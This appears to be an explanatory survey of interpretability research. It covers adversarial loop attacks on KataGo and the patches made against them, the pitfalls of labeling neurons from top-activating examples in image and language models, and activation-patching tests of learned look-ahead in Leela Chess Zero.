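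The researchers didn't overwrite the channels to see whether the evaluation changed, so it isn't known whether the network relies on them. The channels may also reflect a mistake made in earlier layers, since the original network and the one trained on loops begin to diverge noticeably around layer 16 and diverge more strongly around layers 21 and 22.

### Why loops might be hard

Wang and colleagues report a hypothesis from David Wu, KataGo's creator, that could explain this. Information may travel through the network as if going around the loop, with no sign of when it has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe.

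A simple counting rule shows how this could happen. Suppose stone *i* has *ℓᵢ* liberties of its own, and at each step it adds them to the count that the previous stone had one step earlier:

*rᵢ*(*t*) = *ℓᵢ* + *rᵢ*₋₁(*t* − 1), starting from *r*(0) = 0

On a line of stones, the count at the far end reaches the correct total and stays there. On a ring, the last stone passes its count back to the first, so the count keeps growing. After 40 steps, the count for a ring of 20 stones with 6 liberties would be 12 instead of 6. A program that used this rule would eventually overcount the liberties of every ring.

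Nobody has found such a rule in KataGo, and the explanation may be incomplete, because a separate routine already supplies the network with liberty counts as part of its input. If the hypothesis is right, the network must be giving those counts too little weight, or counting something broader, such as how long the group can hold out.

Wu gives a somewhat different account in *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Go Magic's edited version of his interview with the podcast *All Things Go*. Players have a rule of thumb that an eye is false, and so doesn't help a group live, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. This works for ordinary groups but can fail for loops such as the two-headed dragon, in which two eyes that look false keep the group alive. A network that relied on this rule would judge a living loop dead, whereas one that double counted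 would judge a dead loop safe. Both accounts could be true, but only double counting explains the captures. Wu says that people aren't entirely sure why networks make these mistakes.

Another suggested cause was the design of the network. KataGo's network was convolutional, so most of its layers updated each point using only nearby points. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this explanation by training a Go program built on a transformer, in which any part of the board can influence any other within one layer. At 65,536 visits, the program reached ninth place on the public server and won two of three games against professionals. An adversary trained against it still won 78 percent of games at that setting, again by capturing loops.

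Tseng and colleagues also constructed a position on an 11-by-11 board in which Black was winning. With 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9 percent chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the loop, it gave White 1.7 percent, which was about right. So a network can make this mistake without convolution. Double counting could still be the explanation, since a transformer could learn a similar procedure. They suspect that training by self-play causes the mistake, but they didn't test a strong program trained in any other way, and they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid it.

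### Patches and new attacks

In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games from positions with loops. He included sets of examples in which the same group had different numbers of liberties. Within months the original adversary hardly ever won. But it began winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the patched KataGo, which suggests that a shortage of examples was not the only problem.

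Tseng and colleagues also tried a more thorough defense, in which KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The table gives the results for adversaries trained against each version.

| Version attacked | Protection | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | none | 97% | |
| KataGo, May 2023 | five months of training with some loop positions | 47% | |
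| KataGo, December 2023 | a year of such training | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | longer training, with positions from newer attacks | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | repeated training against new adversaries | 59% | 42% |
| Transformer program | different design, no loop positions added | | 78% |

The adversaries differ in strength and training, so the rise from 2023 to 2024 doesn't show that KataGo got worse. Each defense worked against the attacks it was built for. After Wu added positions from the adversary that had won 65 percent to KataGo's training, that adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell to 3 percent. The next adversary succeeded with a larger, oblong loop. Pelrine reproduced that attack by hand on his third attempt, against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits.

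These loops look much the same to a person, and Tseng and colleagues note that anyone who knew how to beat one would almost certainly know how to beat them all. The networks, however, had to learn each one more or less separately.

In the podcast interview that Go Magic adapted, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is still unsolved. KataGo has also changed design. It released its first transformer networks in July 2026 and began switching its self-play to them in August, according to the project's updates. The earlier transformer result gives little reason to expect the design alone to remove the weakness. But the new networks are stronger than that transformer and belong to a training run that has included loop positions for years, so the earlier transformer's 78 percent loss rate may be a poor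 guide to theirs.

### A missing concept, a gap or a different concept

Tseng and colleagues write that leading Go programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes) that amateur humans easily learn", but not recognizing loops is different from not recognizing life and death. Their claim is close to the simplest conclusion, that KataGo never had the concept of a living group, but doesn't establish it. The argument for that conclusion is that a player who had the concept would surely notice that a huge group was one move from capture.

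The argument also implies that people lack concepts they clearly have. If one glaring error showed that a concept was missing, Kasparov would have lacked the concept of a draw when he resigned a drawn game, and beginners who think a two-headed dragon is dead would have no concept of life. And if KataGo had nothing like the concept, its accurate handling of ordinary groups would be very hard to explain.

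KataGo may have the concept but with a gap, like a person's blind spot. Loops hardly occur in self-play, and training on them corrected most of the known errors. But the gap didn't close as it would in a person. Wu points out that people often grasp the idea after a few examples, whereas the network seems to need examples of nearly every variation. This comparison may be unfair to KataGo, because people also get an explanation in words, while KataGo got only a small share of extra games. Even so, if the network already had the right concept and only needed to extend it to loops, nine rounds of training against them should have been enough.

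The last possibility is that KataGo learned a different concept, some measure of safety that agrees with ours on ordinary groups but fails on loops. This explains the 2022 network best, because it accounts for both the confidence of the errors and the large effect of a single stone that changes only the loop. It also fits the transformer program, which became more vulnerable to the original adversary as it grew stronger. One would expect this if the faulty measure was part of what made the program strong. But that trend also has a more mundane explanation. Wang and colleagues noticed that an early version of KataGo resisted one attack apparently because it made many unnecessary defensive moves, some of which happened to save the group.

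The idea that the programs learned a different concept explains the patched versions less well. Their failures depend on details such as the size and shape of the stones inside the loop, so they seem to use a collection of partial rules, as in Othello-GPT, more than a single alternative measure. No one has written down such a measure and shown that it predicts the errors.

KataGo is convenient for testing these ideas because its network also predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, which shows fairly directly which groups it expects to live. A researcher could build several hundred loops whose fate is known, varying their length, liberties and inner stones, along with equally rare shapes that contain no loop. If the network lacks the concept, it should also do badly on the rare shapes without loops. If it has a gap, its errors should be confined to loops, and training on some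 loops should correct its judgment of others. If it has a different concept, the researcher should be able to state the measure in advance and predict which loops the network will get wrong. For example, if the network double counts, it should judge dead loops too safe and overrate short loops more than long ones, because the count goes around short loops more often.

When KataGo played without search, an early adversary beat it by capturing large groups that had few liberties and usually weren't loops, so the network's errors aren't confined to loops. That attack almost never worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. Wu's remark that a large enough loop can still fool KataGo fits poorly with simple double counting, but he was describing a network that had already trained on many loops.

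An intervention could test more directly whether the network shares our concept of a safe group but has a gap for loops, or uses a different concept. The researcher would copy the values of the unusual channels in layer 26 from a position with a broken loop into the matching position with a complete loop. If this corrected the evaluation, the researcher would then alter the same channels on boards with only ordinary groups. If the network's judgment of those groups changed, that would suggest that it uses one measure of safety for all groups, and that this measure differs from ours. If only loops were affected, a gap would be more likely.

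## Naming neurons from the examples that activate them

The researchers who examined KataGo's network started with a concept, the loop, and searched for channels that responded to it. People who label neurons usually work in the opposite direction. They pick a neuron, run the network on a large collection of texts or pictures, and find the ten or twenty inputs that activate the neuron most. Then they label the neuron with something these inputs have in common. If the top ten pictures all contain dogs, they call the neuron a "dog detector".

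The procedure is quick and can turn up concepts that nobody thought to look for, but it uses very little of the evidence. Someone who runs 100,000 pictures through the network and studies only the top ten hasn't looked at the other 99,990, which may include dogs that left the neuron inactive and cars that activated it almost as strongly as the top ten did.

### From fixed lists to written descriptions

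Freiesleben criticized Network Dissection, a 2017 method, for loosely matching units with marked regions of pictures. The method also chose its labels from a fixed list, so if the right concept wasn't on the list, the unit got no label or a wrong one.

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, labeled neurons with free text instead of choosing from a list. Their program, MILAN, represents each neuron by the 15 pictures that activate it most, with the active regions marked. To train it, they collected descriptions of about 20,000 neurons. Three paid participants per neuron looked at its pictures and wrote down what the marked regions had in common. Free text allows labels that a list of objects would miss. One neuron, for example, responds to grass near animals but not to grass alone.

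The participants' descriptions were often accurate but too general. For a neuron that responds to text on screens, people wrote "text". MILAN therefore looks for the description *d* that maximizes

log *p*(*d* | *E*) − log *p*(*d*)

Here *E* is the set of top pictures, *p*(*d* | *E*) is the probability that a person would describe those pictures with *d*, and *p*(*d*) is the probability that a person would use *d* for neurons in general. Suppose people would write "text" for this set 40 percent of the time and for neurons in general 10 percent of the time, while the figures for "text on screens" are 10 percent and 0.5 percent. The ratios are 4 and 20, so the more specific description scores higher. In practice, Hernandez and colleagues gave the second term only a fifth of its weight, because the full weight produced awkward phrases. With that weighting, "text" would score higher in this example.

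This correction for broad labels depends on how people talk, since MILAN doesn't check whether the neuron stays inactive on text that isn't on a screen. Hernandez and colleagues also judged the labels by how closely they matched what people wrote about the same top pictures, so a label could score well even if those people were wrong about the neuron. Some of MILAN's mistakes were obvious. It labeled brass instruments as noodle dishes, and it omitted cupcakes from its label for a neuron that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes.

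In 2023 a team at OpenAI used the language model GPT-4 to label the neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron and wrote a description of it. The team then gave GPT-4 the description and a passage, and asked it to predict the neuron's activation on each token (a word or part of a word). The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey of this work, report that only 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about 0.3 percent, scored at least 0.8. They add that a high score may partly reflect the predicting model's skill at guessing patterns. A low score is just as hard to interpret, because the description may be bad, the predictions may be bad, or no short description may fit the neuron.

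### Neuron 221

A neuron's label can depend on which collection of text researchers search for examples. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of Google's language model BERT. They ran the model on 164,246 questions from the website Quora and looked at neuron 221 in the final layer. The questions that activated it most were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so "song titles" seemed a natural label.

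For the same neuron in the same network, the top examples from Wikipedia began with dates. One was about a football club's talks over a new stadium in June 2006, and another about a British pilot who rammed a German bomber in September 1940. The top examples from novels described people taking things out of coats, pockets and briefcases.

To find out how common this was, the team collected sets of ten sentences from four sources: Quora, two samples of Wikipedia and a collection of novels. Some sets contained the top sentences for randomly chosen neurons. Others contained the top sentences for random directions, which are randomly weighted sums of the layer's 768 outputs. The rest contained sentences drawn at random. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set. They knew each set's source, but not whether its sentences were top examples or a random draw.

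| Ten sentences chosen by | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed | Average number of sentences fitting the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single neuron | 20 of 25 (80%) | 3 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Random direction | 27 of 33 (82%) | 0 | 6 | 6.9 |
| Random draw | 4 of 29 (14%) | 14 | 11 | 5.1 |

The annotators rarely agreed on a pattern in randomly drawn sentences, so they weren't simply imagining the patterns they found. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is not evidence that the neuron represents anything. The patterns also tended to change with the source of the sentences, and the team counted an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four sources.

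Bolukbasi and colleagues partly attribute this to differences between the sources. A simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's source from BERT's activations, so each source occupies its own region of the possible activations, and the sentences with the most extreme values in one source need not resemble those in another. Within a source, BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. If one question about a song has an extreme value in some direction, other questions about songs probably do too, and they fill the top ten even if the direction has nothing to do with songs.

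The team tested this second idea by comparing how similar a set's top sentences were to each other with how similar each sentence was to its nearest neighbors. As expected, the two distributions overlapped more for sets with a pattern (0.026) than for sets without one (0.010), but both overlaps were small on a scale from 0 to 1. The idea is plausible, but this measurement supports it only weakly.

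A few odd sentences also came up repeatedly. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top sentence for 56 neurons, and the most unusual 1 percent of Quora questions filled 48 percent of the top places. Several neurons, like neuron 221, had top questions full of nested quotation marks. Leaving out the unusual sentences did not solve the problem. The annotators were another cause, since one recorded 0.56 patterns per set on average and another recorded 1.6.

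Some directions kept their meaning across sources. The team sorted the sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether each of 915 common tokens became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. Within a single source, this happened for 23 to 30 percent of neuron–token pairs, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. It happened in all four sources for only 1.9 percent of pairs, but that is still far more than chance would produce. Someone reading the top ten sentences would probably miss these patterns, because a sentence has many other properties that could stand out.

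The neurons in this study were the numbers that BERT's last layer outputs for a sentence, while most later work labels the hidden units inside a layer. The network applies a separate rule to each hidden unit, which gives more reason to expect single units to mean something, so the result for random directions may not apply to them. The warning about sources does seem to apply, since Ramaswamy and colleagues ran into the same problem with an image network. "Song titles" may be a good description of neuron 221 on Quora, but it becomes a mislabel if it is used without specifying that dataset.

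### Too broad and too narrow

Even with a single collection, the way researchers score a label determines which mistakes they can find. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show this with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron is active on the first three. A label amounts to a prediction that the neuron will be active on the pictures that show the concept, and there are several ways to score that prediction:

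recall = active pictures that show the concept ÷ all active pictures

precision = active pictures that show the concept ÷ all pictures that show the concept

overlap = active pictures that show the concept ÷ pictures that are active, show the concept, or both

| Label | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/2 = 1 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| "pet" | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 |
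| "animal" | 3/3 = 1 | 3/6 = 0.5 | 3/6 = 0.5 |

"Pet" is the right label, but the broader label "animal" also has perfect recall, as would "thing in a photograph". Precision doesn't distinguish "pet" from the narrower label "dog", because both score perfectly. Only "pet" has a perfect overlap score.

Checking whether a label fits a neuron's top examples measures recall. The check leaves out the pictures that didn't activate the neuron, so it can't reject a label for being too broad. Researchers who test a label by generating new inputs from it are measuring precision, and they can miss that the label is too narrow. If a neuron responds to both dogs and cats, but they ask an image generator only for dogs, the neuron will be active on every picture and they won't discover that it also responds to cats.

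Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests for any scoring method. Both start with a correct label for a neuron and a record marking which inputs show the concept. The missing labels test erases about half of those marks at random, as if the label covered only half of what it should. The extra labels test marks inputs that don't show the concept, about as many as those that do, which doubles the label's breadth. A sensible score should fall in both tests. The researchers ran them on real neurons and probes from vision and language models, and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. A method passed if its score fell noticeably for more than 90 percent of neurons in every version of the tests.

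Only five of the 18 methods passed. The table shows some of the results for the real networks.

| Scoring method | Score fell when half the labels were missing | Score fell when labels were doubled | Passed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | no |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | no |
| Correlation on ordinary inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
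| Overlap | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| F1 (combines precision and recall) | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |

The other two that passed were cosine similarity and a measure called AUPRC, which summarizes precision and recall at every possible cutoff.

Most of the failures involve rare concepts. Suppose a neuron is active on 10 inputs out of 100,000. If a label covers those 10 and another 10 by mistake, accuracy drops only from 100 to 99.99 percent, while overlap drops from 1 to 0.5.

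Correlation passed on ordinary inputs but failed with the sampling OpenAI used in 2023, which mixes the examples that activate a neuron most with random ones. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 of each. If a neuron is active on 0.2 percent of inputs and its label covers twice as many, the label wrongly covers another 0.2 percent. A sample of 25 random inputs has about a 5 percent chance of including any of these, so this test would usually miss the mistake.

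Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scores on neurons whose correct labels they already knew, mostly output neurons of image classifiers and similar models. They measured how well each score ranked right labels above wrong ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Ordinary correlation did best, at 0.88, while recall reached 0.67 and correlation on top and random inputs reached 0.66. These neurons are easy cases because people trained them to match named classes. A neuron in the middle of a network may have no label that would score well. The sanity checks are also only a minimum requirement, as Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge. A score that passes them can detect a label that covers half or twice as many inputs as it should, but may still miss smaller errors.

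### New text and altered neurons

These problems affected the labels that GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2 XL. In 2023, Jing Huang and colleagues retested some of the highest-scoring labels by checking whether each neuron was active on all the text that fitted its label and on no other text. Many of the labels had rather low F1 scores, which Oikarinen and colleagues attribute to the original scoring's use of both top-activating and random inputs. Huang's team also changed the neurons' activations and found little or no sign that the neurons had the effects their labels implied.

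Feldhus and Kopf regard tests that change a neuron's activation as the most rigorous, and note that most automatic scores still measure only correlation. If the label is "legal clauses", for example, raising the neuron's activation should make legal wording more likely. If it doesn't, the label may be wrong, or it may correctly describe what activates the neuron but not how the neuron affects the output.

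The inputs that activate a neuron can suggest a different label than its effect on the output does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, that raises the probability of the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, a question about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. Someone looking only at the inputs might reasonably conclude that the neuron mixes the unrelated concepts of passwords and scripture. Its effect on the output gives a simpler label, "makes 'John' more likely".

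#### Features from sparse autoencoders

For several years, many researchers thought single neurons were the wrong thing to label. Anthropic (2023) argued that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. Its example was a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping combinations of neurons.

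Researchers tried to separate these combinations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activations of the first. It writes a layer's activations *x* as a weighted sum of directions from a much longer list:

*x* ≈ *h*₁*d*₁ + *h*₂*d*₂ + … + *h*ₘ*d*ₘ

Training favors sums that approximate *x* with most of the weights *h* at zero, and each direction *d* becomes a candidate feature. *Methodological disaster zone*, a critical commentary, points out that the method assumes the network stores at least some of its features as directions that may overlap.

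Sparse autoencoders are trained to explain activations with few features, which can lead to wrong labels. For example, a layer with two neurons might have three feature directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). Activations of (0.71, 0.71) could come from the first two features together, each with a weight of 0.71, or from the third alone. A sparse autoencoder would tend to use the third alone. If the text actually contained the first two concepts, the label would be wrong, and the error could not be detected from the activations.

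Features also need names, and researchers usually choose them by showing each feature's top examples to a language model, so they face the same problems as with neurons. Features are active very rarely, and accuracy and the mix of top and random inputs work worst in such cases. Feldhus and Kopf also cite work from 2025 in which ordinary probes outperformed features from sparse autoencoders, as well as doubts about how well such features steer a model. The usual summary scores can be high even for features from networks with random weights.

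#### Predicting neurons from their labels

Labels for neurons have improved a lot since 2023. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run experiments on the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model, and write descriptions of them. Given a description, a second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. A model also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Finally, the researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This undid 73 percent of the damage that such a simulation could undo.

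The 95 percent figure is weak evidence that the label is precise, because random text is easy to rule out. Suppose a neuron responds to Colorado but its label is "American places", and 3 percent of random passages mention an American place. The label would fit every passage that activates the neuron and only 3 percent of the random ones, so its accuracy on an equal mix would be 98.5 percent. A fairer test would replace the random text with passages about Utah and Nevada.

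Writing text that activates the neuron has the opposite weakness, since a label that is too narrow can easily pass. The simulation is the best of the three tests. It requires a prediction for each token and scores the predictions by their effect on the model, so a label should lose points for being either too broad or too narrow. But it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues justify this limit with their finding that strong activations account for most of a neuron's influence. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the parts of the model they studied, the model's loss (a measure of how bad its predictions are) rose by only 2.9 percent.

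Labels can also be useful without being exact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons based on the passages that activated them most, their automatic descriptions and their effects on the output, then used those neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They also steered the model about as well as trained methods did. This is good evidence for the labels of the chosen neurons but much weaker evidence for the average label, because the researchers could pick the best candidates from a very large number.

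### Does a neuron have one job?

The new results have reopened the question of whether neurons are worth labeling. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire, co-wrote *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, and started the OpenAI project that labeled GPT-2 XL's neurons. By that project's most generous measure, about 1.7 percent of those neurons were interpretable.

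Cammarata now estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, so a neuron with a different job on each side can count as two poles with one main job each. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. He also thinks researchers, himself included, misread the famous examples of superposition. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*, he now says the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape common to both. If so, the neuron should also respond to V shapes on things that are neither cats nor cars, which is easy to test.

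He presents the 90 percent as rough and preliminary, and says it depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as a single thing. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its activations seemed unrelated but came just before the word "boat", which the labeling tool missed because it used only the earlier text.

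Almost any neuron can be said to have one job if the job is described broadly enough. "The Titanic", "sea voyages" and "travel and technology in the age of steam" could each be the Titanic neuron's one job, but they predict different activations, and counting jobs doesn't show which is right. Cammarata's explanation of how neurons acquire extra meanings makes this problem worse. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Given this history, it makes sense to see the neuron as having one job with offshoots, but the label "iy" would miss "do it yourself", and a label that covered both would have to list them.

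Cammarata would probably not be troubled by this. He thinks the exact number matters little, and that why things share a neuron matters more. If they share it for a reason, a researcher can hope to find that reason, whereas under superposition the combination would be close to arbitrary. This difference affects how hard it is to find a good label, not whether the existing labels are accurate.

Shone and Dunlap, whose work Anthropic published in November, reached a similar view using a different measurement. A neuron of the kind they studied contributes its activation multiplied by a fixed list of numbers, so its output always points along the same line and only its size and sign change. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure covers only what neurons contribute, and a neuron that contributes one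 concept can still respond to several kinds of input. The "John" neuron does this with at least two unrelated kinds of text, so the older measure would count it as mixed although this one would not.

The two results therefore differ more than they seem to. If Shone and Dunlap are right, researchers can expect a short and accurate label for what a neuron adds in a given case. That wouldn't validate the many existing labels that describe inputs, and might even show that some of them are irrelevant. If Cammarata is right, most neurons have a main function that someone could describe. A label written from ten top examples could still misidentify that function, or identify it and omit the others. For example, Tigges and colleagues describe a Colorado neuron that occasionally responds to tornadoes instead. The label "Colorado" would score very well on almost any test but fail whenever the neuron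 responded to a tornado. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

*Media Monitor* reports objections from two critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be right, because a person could know the main job of 90 percent of an engine's parts and still understand very little about how it runs.

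The objection most relevant to labels comes from testingthewaters (2026), who asks in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* which prompts and documents Goodfire used, and suggests trying gibberish, attempts to get around a model's safety training, strange strings known to confuse models, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. The lesson of neuron 221 applies to these better labels too. A label written from ordinary web text would deserve much more trust if it also predicted activations on such unusual inputs.

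A subtler version of the same problem arises in models like the one Tigges and colleagues studied, which divide many of their neurons into groups called experts. A component called the router sends each token to only a few of these groups. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) found that expert neurons in two such models look unusually selective when measured on the tokens the router sends them. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of the selectivity came from the sorting. For example, a neuron that only receives place names will have place names as its top examples. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. It has announced a test of the 90 percent figure but has not yet published it.

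The same study measured how many neurons someone would have to label to account for a model's behavior. Across 23 open models, it counted how many neurons had to stay active on each token to keep the model's loss from rising more than 2.9 percent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If 95 percent of the labels in the largest model were right, about 14,000 of the neurons it needs for a single token would still be mislabeled, and the top examples wouldn't show which. These counts aren't evidence against the claim that each neuron has one job.

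## Interventions inside a chess network: the case of look-ahead

Most neuron labels describe what activates the neuron, but "look-ahead" names a procedure, that of computing the consequences of future moves before choosing the present one. Knowing when a unit is active is therefore not enough to tell whether the label fits. Researchers have instead tested it by changing activations inside Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source engine modeled on AlphaZero.

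Like AlphaZero, the full engine uses search to look ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without search to see whether it does something similar on its own, in a single pass from position to move. A bot that plays this way has reached ratings above 2600 on Lichess, far above most amateurs. The network might still deserve the label "shallow pattern matching" if, for example, it plays a knight fork because forks usually work, without computing what comes next. McGrath and colleagues had found a hint of one-move look-ahead in AlphaZero's network, but their probes couldn't show that the network used it.

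Leela's network is a transformer. It keeps a separate list of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares and updates the lists over 15 layers. Information moves between squares mainly through attention heads, 24 per layer. Each head has 4,096 attention weights, which set how much information each square receives from every square, including itself. The final score of a move depends only on the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would also store information about future moves in the lists for the squares involved.

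Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with only one winning move, and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a much smaller network did not, to remove positions that simple patterns can solve. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. They count each side's turn as a move, so the rook's move is the third. If Leela looks ahead, h4 should matter to its choice of the knight move.

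### Copying, cutting and probing

Their first test was activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the network into another. For each puzzle, they altered the position by adding or removing a pawn or by moving a piece, choosing a change that made Leela reject the correct move but hardly affected the smaller network. They then ran Leela on both positions, copied the activations for one square at one layer from the altered run into the original run, and ran the remaining layers. If this made the correct move less likely, the original activations for that square held information the network needed.

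They measured the drop in log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the correct move. At layer 10, copying the third move's landing square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50 percent to 13 percent. Among squares that were neither the landing square of the first or third move nor the place where the two positions differed, even the most influential in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

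The smaller network served as a check against shallow patterns. If a simple pattern were enough to detect the altered piece, the smaller network should have detected it too. This check works only for patterns that a small network can learn.

Information on h4 could matter for reasons unrelated to the knight move, so the researchers next tested for a connection between the two squares. When they patched heads one at a time, the twelfth head in layer 12 stood out. In 29.8 percent of puzzles, its largest weight carried information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting this single weight to zero, a form of ablation, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would take a move's probability from 50 percent to 18 percent. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

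A related ablation comes closest to testing whether the network computes consequences. Some of Leela's attention heads have weights that follow the moves of a particular piece, including 29 for rooks. In the example, the researchers would stop the rook heads from carrying information out of h4, except to the rook's current square. The network could still register the rook's move to h4 but should have trouble computing what the rook would attack from there. This type of ablation lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles tested. Blocking heads for other pieces or blocking a random square had little effect. A network that only recognized the shape of the current position would have no obvious need for information about what a piece would attack after moving.

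The last test was a probe, meant to exclude the possibility that the network marks h4 as important without representing a move there. The probe gives every square *y* a score based on its activations *h_y* and those of the first move's landing square, *h*₁:

score(*y*) = (*U h_y*) · (*V h*₁) + *c*

Training sets the tables of numbers *U* and *V* and the constant *c*, and the probe picks the square with the highest score. On puzzles not used in its training, it picked the third move's landing square 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for a probe on an untrained network. A second probe of the same form then identified the square the piece would come from.

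### Longer lines and learned combinations

These tests make it unlikely that Leela simply reacts to the current position, but a richer kind of pattern matching could pass all of them. Leela may have learned a combination as a single pattern, such as a knight sacrifice that forces a pawn to capture and opens the way for a rook. The rook's landing square would be part of that pattern, so a probe could find it, and patching that square or cutting its link to the knight's square would spoil the match. The same piece-movement heads serve many positions, which is evidence against a catalog of separate combinations, but a network could also build its patterns from shared parts.

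The detailed results give this rival explanation some support. In 83 percent of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. In the unfiltered puzzles, the figure is 47 percent. When the squares differ, the effects are generally much weaker, and the single weight in layer 12 matters less than the other 4,095 together. The opponent's reply also seems to have no strong effect, although a person looking ahead would have to consider it. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to matter. They claim look-ahead only for some difficult positions and don't precisely describe the algorithm.

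*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth turns. A probe could still read the seventh move's landing square, but with low accuracy. Patching the fifth move's square had a strong effect in some kinds of puzzle and almost none in others. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the first move's square, and it mattered more if the line ended in checkmate. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect.

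Cruz also found that this head responds to the same arrangement of captures both at the start of a line and two moves later. A look-ahead procedure would reuse one mechanism at different depths in this way. But one would also expect pattern matching to depend on a particular arrangement of captures, and Cruz says the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

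Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per puzzle, so Cruz also collected 609 positions where Leela gave two good first moves roughly equal probability. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers several lines. The result shows that future squares in both lines affect the choice, but it is weaker evidence that the network compares the lines. The probabilities must add up to one, so anything that lowers one move's probability will tend to raise the other's.

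Cruz suggests that future work test the network on a slightly changed version of chess. This test might help more. If a rook could move only four squares, a procedure that works out the rook's moves might need one correction, while a store of learned combinations would need many.

### Solutions that disappear

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026) show that the network often doesn't play the move its look-ahead supports, although the label "look-ahead" might also lead someone to expect it to. They read the network's preferred move after each layer with the logit lens, a method that switches off the contributions of all later layers and passes the result to the output stage. These intermediate preferences produce weak but meaningful play. In a tournament between the layers, the estimated rating rose from 609 after the first layer to 1,670 after the next-to-last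 and 2,268 for the full network.

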